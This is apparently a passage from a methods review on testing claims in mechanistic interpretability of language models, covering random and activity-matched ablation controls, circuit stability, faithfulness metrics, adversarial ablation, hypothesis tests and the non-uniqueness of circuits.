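$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}.$$

None of Huang's 1,000 random sets matched the chosen heads, so $p$ is 0.001. The lowest possible $p$ is 0.048 with 20 random sets and 0.25 with three, however large the difference is.

Comparing the chosen set with a single random set can be misleading. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) describes a set of heads in the language model OLMo whose ablation lowered accuracy on one task by 80.5 percentage points, twice the drop from ablating one random set. But ablating ten random sets lowered accuracy by an average of 57.5 points, with a standard deviation of 18.1, which puts the chosen set only about 1.3 standard deviations above the average.

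The control should also match the type of component, because removing an MLP block usually takes away much more than removing a head. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* replaces heads with heads and MLP blocks with MLP blocks in its control.

### Sets with the same activity

Random neurons are a weak control because most are nearly inactive, so almost any set of very active neurons would outperform them. *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* (2026) therefore adds control sets with the same number of neurons per layer as the chosen set and a similar average activation and probability of being active.

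Even if random features have the same individual activations as the chosen ones, the size of the intervention can still differ. Ten SAE features of strength 1 add up to a vector of length 10 if their directions coincide, but only about 3.2 if they are perpendicular. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) therefore adds random features until their combined vector is about as long as the one from the chosen features.

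*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) provides a useful example of an activity control. Llama-3.3-70B sometimes corrects itself during steering. Ablating 26 SAE features associated with self-correction made this less common, while ablating three other sets of 26, matched for how often and how strongly they activate, did not. Both kinds of ablation affected the quality of the model's first attempt similarly, so general damage probably does not explain the difference.

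For a steering direction, the equivalent control is a random vector of the same length. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), steering Qwen 3.5-2B along a language direction changed its output from English to text with 99.4% Chinese characters. Steering with a random vector of the same length produced 2.7% Chinese characters.

*Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) uses two further controls. One ablates neurons with unusually large weights, and the other ablates more and more random neurons to see how many it takes to do as much damage as ablating the chosen ones.

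None of these controls rules out a steady signal, like the one from the twelve neurons that helped Qwen3-0.6B with every capital question. Ruling one out requires replacing the activations with values from other prompts of the same kind.

### New prompts and unrelated tasks

Choosing the components with the largest measured effects also favours those whose measurements were too high by chance. Suppose none of the 459,000 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B has any effect on a behaviour, but each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The top 20 would still appear to contribute about 0.04 each, or 0.8 in total. This apparent effect would disappear on new prompts.

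Huang's ranking of all 144 heads was consistent across the two halves of the data, with a rank correlation of 0.974. New prompts of the same form can't show whether a set depends on the exact wording, so a researcher should also test rephrasings.

An effect that survives on new prompts may still not be specific to the task. Huang measured the same five heads' effect on addition problems and found that their effect on copying was only 0.139 larger. About two thirds of the damage to copying also appeared in arithmetic. The difference wasn't clearly larger than for random heads ($p$ = 0.078), and the evidence was weaker in a planned repeat with 500 examples ($p$ = 0.274). In a smaller model, DistilGPT2, the chosen heads passed this test.

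*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares circuits for six tasks in five models. For circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks chosen by integrated gradients, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. With RelP, the difference was 5.4 points. The circuits for different tasks shared most of their components, mainly MLP blocks.

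Circuits built from individual neurons were much more specific to their task, but they varied from prompt to prompt. Neurons that appeared in the circuits of at least half of a task's prompts typically made up only about 4% of any one prompt's circuit. For heads and MLP blocks, the share was 78% to 89%.

A set can also be too specific to support the claim made about it. In Yavuz's two-step questions, patching twelve neurons chosen for one question typically removed 1.5 to 1.9 times that question's margin, enough to reverse the answer. The same neurons removed only 9% to 18% of the margin on other two-step questions. They are evidence about one question, since a claim about two-step reasoning in general would need neurons whose effect carries over to other questions.

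### A range of strengths

Full replacement is a large intervention, so it helps to also try moving each activation only part of the way to its replacement value. Suppose full replacement lowers the margin from 4.0 to 2.8. If the margin is 3.7, 3.4 and 3.1 at a quarter, half and three quarters of the way, the output depends on the set even for small changes. If the margin instead stays at 4.0 until three quarters and then drops, the effect may come from pushing the model into an unusual state or from saturation, so the researcher should check whether the activation values beyond that point occur on ordinary prompts.

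The strength of the perturbation used to choose the components also matters. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) created comparison prompts for GPT-2 small by adding noise to the word vectors, with amplitudes from 0.01 to 5. The circuits they found changed with the amplitude, and the overlap between circuits varied most at around 0.2. A circuit that explains the response to a small change in the prompt may therefore not explain the response to a large one.

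### Choosing again on fresh data

If a second selection gives a very different list, the particular components on the first list don't mean much, even if ablating them has a reliable effect. The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of components in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Two sets of 20 that share 15 have an index of 15/25, or 0.6.

Méloux and colleagues resampled the same prompts with replacement 100 times and repeated the whole selection on each sample. Across three small models and three tasks, the average index between the resulting circuits was 0.56. The average was about 0.8 when they generated new datasets or paraphrased the prompts. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Two sets of 20 reach that if they share 18.

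Much of the instability comes from real differences between prompts. When effects were measured exactly in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often about half the average effect. With gradient estimates, it often exceeded the average. The circuit also depends on the selection method's settings. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, some combinations of settings produced circuits whose overlap with the median circuit was below 0.1.

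These figures probably overstate the problem for good circuits, because many of the circuits were poor. On the Mary-and-John task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the circuits had 3 to 12 connections and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts.

### Faithfulness depends on the measurement

The controls compare the chosen set with other sets, but they don't show how much of the behaviour it accounts for. Faithfulness and completeness do show this, although both depend heavily on how the researcher measures them.

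Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the Mary-and-John circuit, which had kept 87% of the margin in the original test. Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the score, and in one version the median score across prompts was well above 100%. Taking replacement values from single prompts instead of averages lowered the score, as did ablating at every word instead of only those outside the circuit.

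Even the order of averaging and dividing affects the faithfulness score. Suppose the full model has margins of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has margins of 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average margin by the full model's gives a faithfulness of 98%. Dividing the margins for each prompt first gives 75% and 1,000%, which average to 538%.

Average faithfulness can also be high when the circuit does poorly on individual prompts. If the model has a margin of 3 on two prompts and the circuit has margins of 6 and 0, the average faithfulness is 100%. Miller and colleagues found that the Mary-and-John circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts, so they recommend reporting the worst cases too.

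Some of this sensitivity can't be removed, because the ablation partly defines the task. In a tiny transformer built to run a known program, one connection carries only the position of each token. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the circuit must include the connection. Resampling preserves the information, because every prompt has the same positions, so the connection can be left out. A claim that holds under only one kind of ablation should be limited to that kind.

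### How errors cancel when most of the model is ablated

A circuit can get perfect scores for faithfulness and completeness and still leave out important components. Suppose component K adds 1 to the margin, X adds 3 and Y subtracts 3, so the model's margin is 1. K alone also gives a margin of 1, and removing K from the full model gives 0. The circuit containing only K therefore has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, the ideal values. Yet ablating X alone lowers the margin to −2, and the model gives the wrong answer.

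In a large model, thousands of components lie outside the circuit, so a search for the smallest faithful circuit can leave out important components whose effects happen to cancel. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues argue in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) that this problem probably affects much of the existing work on finding circuits.

Their remedy is to require the output to stay nearly the same when the circuit $C$ runs together with any subset $S$ of the other components:

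$$m(C \cup S) \approx m(M) \quad \text{for every } S \subseteq M \setminus C.$$

There are too many subsets to test, so researchers can sample them at random. In the example, one subset in four keeps Y but drops X, so random sampling quickly exposes the problem. But if the failure requires a particular combination of 20 components, a random subset has about a one-in-a-million chance of producing it. An adversarial test instead uses gradients to search for the most damaging combination.

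### Parameter decomposition

*Parameter decomposition* builds this requirement into the choice of components. It divides the model's weights instead of its activations, writing each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices called subcomponents. A second network learns to predict the *causal importance* $g_i$ of each subcomponent on each token, a number between 0 and 1. During training, the researchers multiply the subcomponent by a number

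$$m_i \in [g_i, 1].$$

A subcomponent with an importance of 1 stays intact, and one with an importance of 0 can be weakened by any amount. Training penalises both changes in the model's output and high importance values, so a subcomponent should get a high value only where the model needs it. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) randomly chooses the multipliers that weaken the subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues added adversarially chosen multipliers and applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. On average, the model used 205 of about 10,000 active subcomponents per token.

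The full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 as the continuation of "The princess lost". Two searches looked for the subcomponents that produce this prediction. One tested only the complete removal of everything else and found six subcomponents. The other also tested random and adversarial removal and found 150.

| What happens to the other subcomponents | Probability of "her" with the 6 | Probability of "her" with the 150 |
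|---|---|---|
| Complete removal | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Removal by random amounts | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Removal by adversarially chosen amounts | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six components also predict "her" after "The lady lost", so they would pass tests with random ablation and a new prompt. There is also a plausible explanation of how they work, in which some carry the information that a princess is female and others respond to the verb. But they give "her" a much higher probability than the full model does, which is a warning sign. Bushnaq and colleagues explain that the six don't suppress other pathways that would predict different words. Completely removing the other components hides this by switching those pathways off.

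An adversarial test can also be too strict, because an adversary can combine many small interferences between overlapping features into a large error that would almost never occur otherwise. Requiring the adversary to make the same choice for every prompt in a batch limits this. Bushnaq and colleagues have not settled how much robustness an explanation needs, but they suggest considering which ablations a researcher might realistically want to perform.

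Their own decomposition is only partly robust. The divergence from the original model's output was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search and 40.2 after 320. Even without an adversary, the model with only the subcomponents of importance above zero predicted text only about as well as the original had after 12% of its training.

### Statistical tests of circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual claims about circuits into three strict tests.

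- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each score higher than the other on about half of the prompts.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the remaining model's scores should be unrelated to the full model's.
- Minimality: removing any connection in the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant one, which they estimate by adding random connections to the circuit.

Two circuits that programmers had written into the weights passed all three tests. Researchers had found four other circuits in trained models. Of these, the circuit for continuing repeated sequences passed the independence and minimality tests, and the one for Python documentation passed only minimality. The Mary-and-John circuit and the circuit for choosing a later year failed all three. About 20% of the connections in the Mary-and-John circuit and 50% in the later-year circuit could be removed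 with little loss of faithfulness.

Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the data didn't reveal a problem, and problems are easier to miss with few prompts. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often their tests miss a real difference.

They also compared each circuit with random ones. A circuit has to be more faithful than at least 96 out of 100 random circuits to show, with 95% confidence, that it is more faithful than 90% of all random circuits. The Mary-and-John and later-year circuits met this threshold even when the random circuits contained 90% of the model's connections. Both are clearly better than chance, even though they fail the strict tests.

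For these two circuits, ablating the circuit with values from a similar prompt did more damage than ablating the whole model in the same way. This can happen because replacing every value reproduces the model's normal output on the other prompt, while replacing only the circuit's values mixes values from both prompts. The amount of damage alone is therefore a poor measure of a circuit's quality.

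### When several explanations fit

Even an explanation that passes these tests may not be the only one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes exclusive or, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network is small enough that they could test every possible circuit, and 85 reproduced its behaviour perfectly. Each circuit could be read as a sequence of logic gates in 535.8 ways on average, giving 45,543 explanations.

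The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the width of the hidden layers increased from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number but didn't solve the problem.

The toy networks' circuits only had to work with everything else removed, so errors could cancel out. Toy networks may also exaggerate the problem, but Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found something similar in GPT-2 in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. After finding one circuit for the Mary-and-John task, they searched for another with a penalty for reusing the first one's connections. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 connections and share only 96, but each chose the right name every time with all other connections set to zero.

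Removing either circuit lowered accuracy to about 46%, close to guessing between two names. This makes it doubtful that the model normally contains two independent mechanisms. Removing the first circuit leaves 93% of the second in place, so accuracy should have stayed high if the second worked in the intact model. Either the 96 shared connections are essential, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is off. Chen and colleagues, however, argue that such alternatives are part of the model's normal operation, and they prove that circuits with little overlap can arise from superposition under certain assumptions. Yavuz found non-overlapping groups of neurons that can each flip an answer, which also shows that a sufficient set isn't necessarily unique.

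One response is that an incompatible circuit with equally good evidence undermines the claim that the model computes the answer in one particular way, so the field needs stricter criteria. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring a causal reason for leaving each component out. They doubt that preferring the smallest circuit is enough, since a competitor may have only one more component.

The other response is to claim only that the chosen set is one sufficient set. Chen and colleagues favour this reading. Méloux and colleagues consider it reasonable if the purpose is to predict or control the model, and note that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics also describe the same motion in different terms. The dispute over whether learned subspaces are an illusion also depended partly on this choice of purpose.

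The weaker claim is the better default because most published evidence supports only that. It is enough for a researcher who wants to change an answer and checks the result, but not for someone who wants to remove a dangerous behaviour by deleting a circuit, since another set of components may still produce the behaviour.

### Judging a claim about 20 neurons

Suppose a paper claims that the 20 most active neurons in a language model implement subject–verb agreement, on the evidence that zeroing them lowers the average margin between the correct and incorrect verb forms from 4.0 to 1.0. Because the neurons were chosen for their activity, they may only provide a steady signal that is the same for singular and plural subjects. The first test to ask for is therefore activation patching from prompts with the opposite grammatical number, such as "The parent" for "The parents".

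| Test | Result in favour of the claim | Result against it | What the result against it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch the 20 from prompts with the opposite number | the margin changes sign | it stays near 4.0 | the neurons carry little information about number |
| Zero 1,000 random sets from the same layers | almost none lower the margin by 3.0 | many do | the layers matter more than these neurons |
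| Zero equally active sets | the margin falls by about 0.3 | it falls by about 3.0 | removing any very active neurons does this damage |
| Repeat the ablation with new nouns and sentence forms | a similar fall | a much smaller fall | the result depends on the original prompts |
| Zero the 20 on questions about capitals | little change | a similar fall | the model needs the neurons for many tasks |
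| Replace a quarter, half and three quarters of each activation | a steady fall | a sudden drop near the end | the effect may come from an unusual state |
| Choose 20 neurons again on fresh prompts | at least 18 are the same | only a few are | the list depends on the sample |
| Ablate everything except the 20 | the margin stays near 4.0 | it falls to near 0 | the neurons aren't sufficient |
| Ablate only the 20, using means | the margin falls to near 0 | it stays near 3.0 | other components can produce most of the behaviour |
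| Keep the 20 and ablate random and adversarial subsets of the rest | the margin stays near 4.0 | some subsets make it negative | important components are missing from the set |

If neurons are ranked by activation, a good result on fresh prompts would be weak evidence that the chosen set explains the behaviour, because neurons that are very active on all text will rank highest every time.

If patching changes nothing and ablating equally active sets does the same damage, the claim is wrong, and the paper has shown only that the model needs some of its most active neurons. If the set passes the first seven tests but isn't sufficient, the neurons contribute to agreement without implementing it. If it is sufficient only when everything else is ablated, the paper should say so. If it passes every test, the paper can claim that these 20 neurons are sufficient and largely necessary for agreement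 on this kind of prompt, under the ablations it used. To claim that they are the model's only mechanism for agreement, it would also need evidence that no other set passes.
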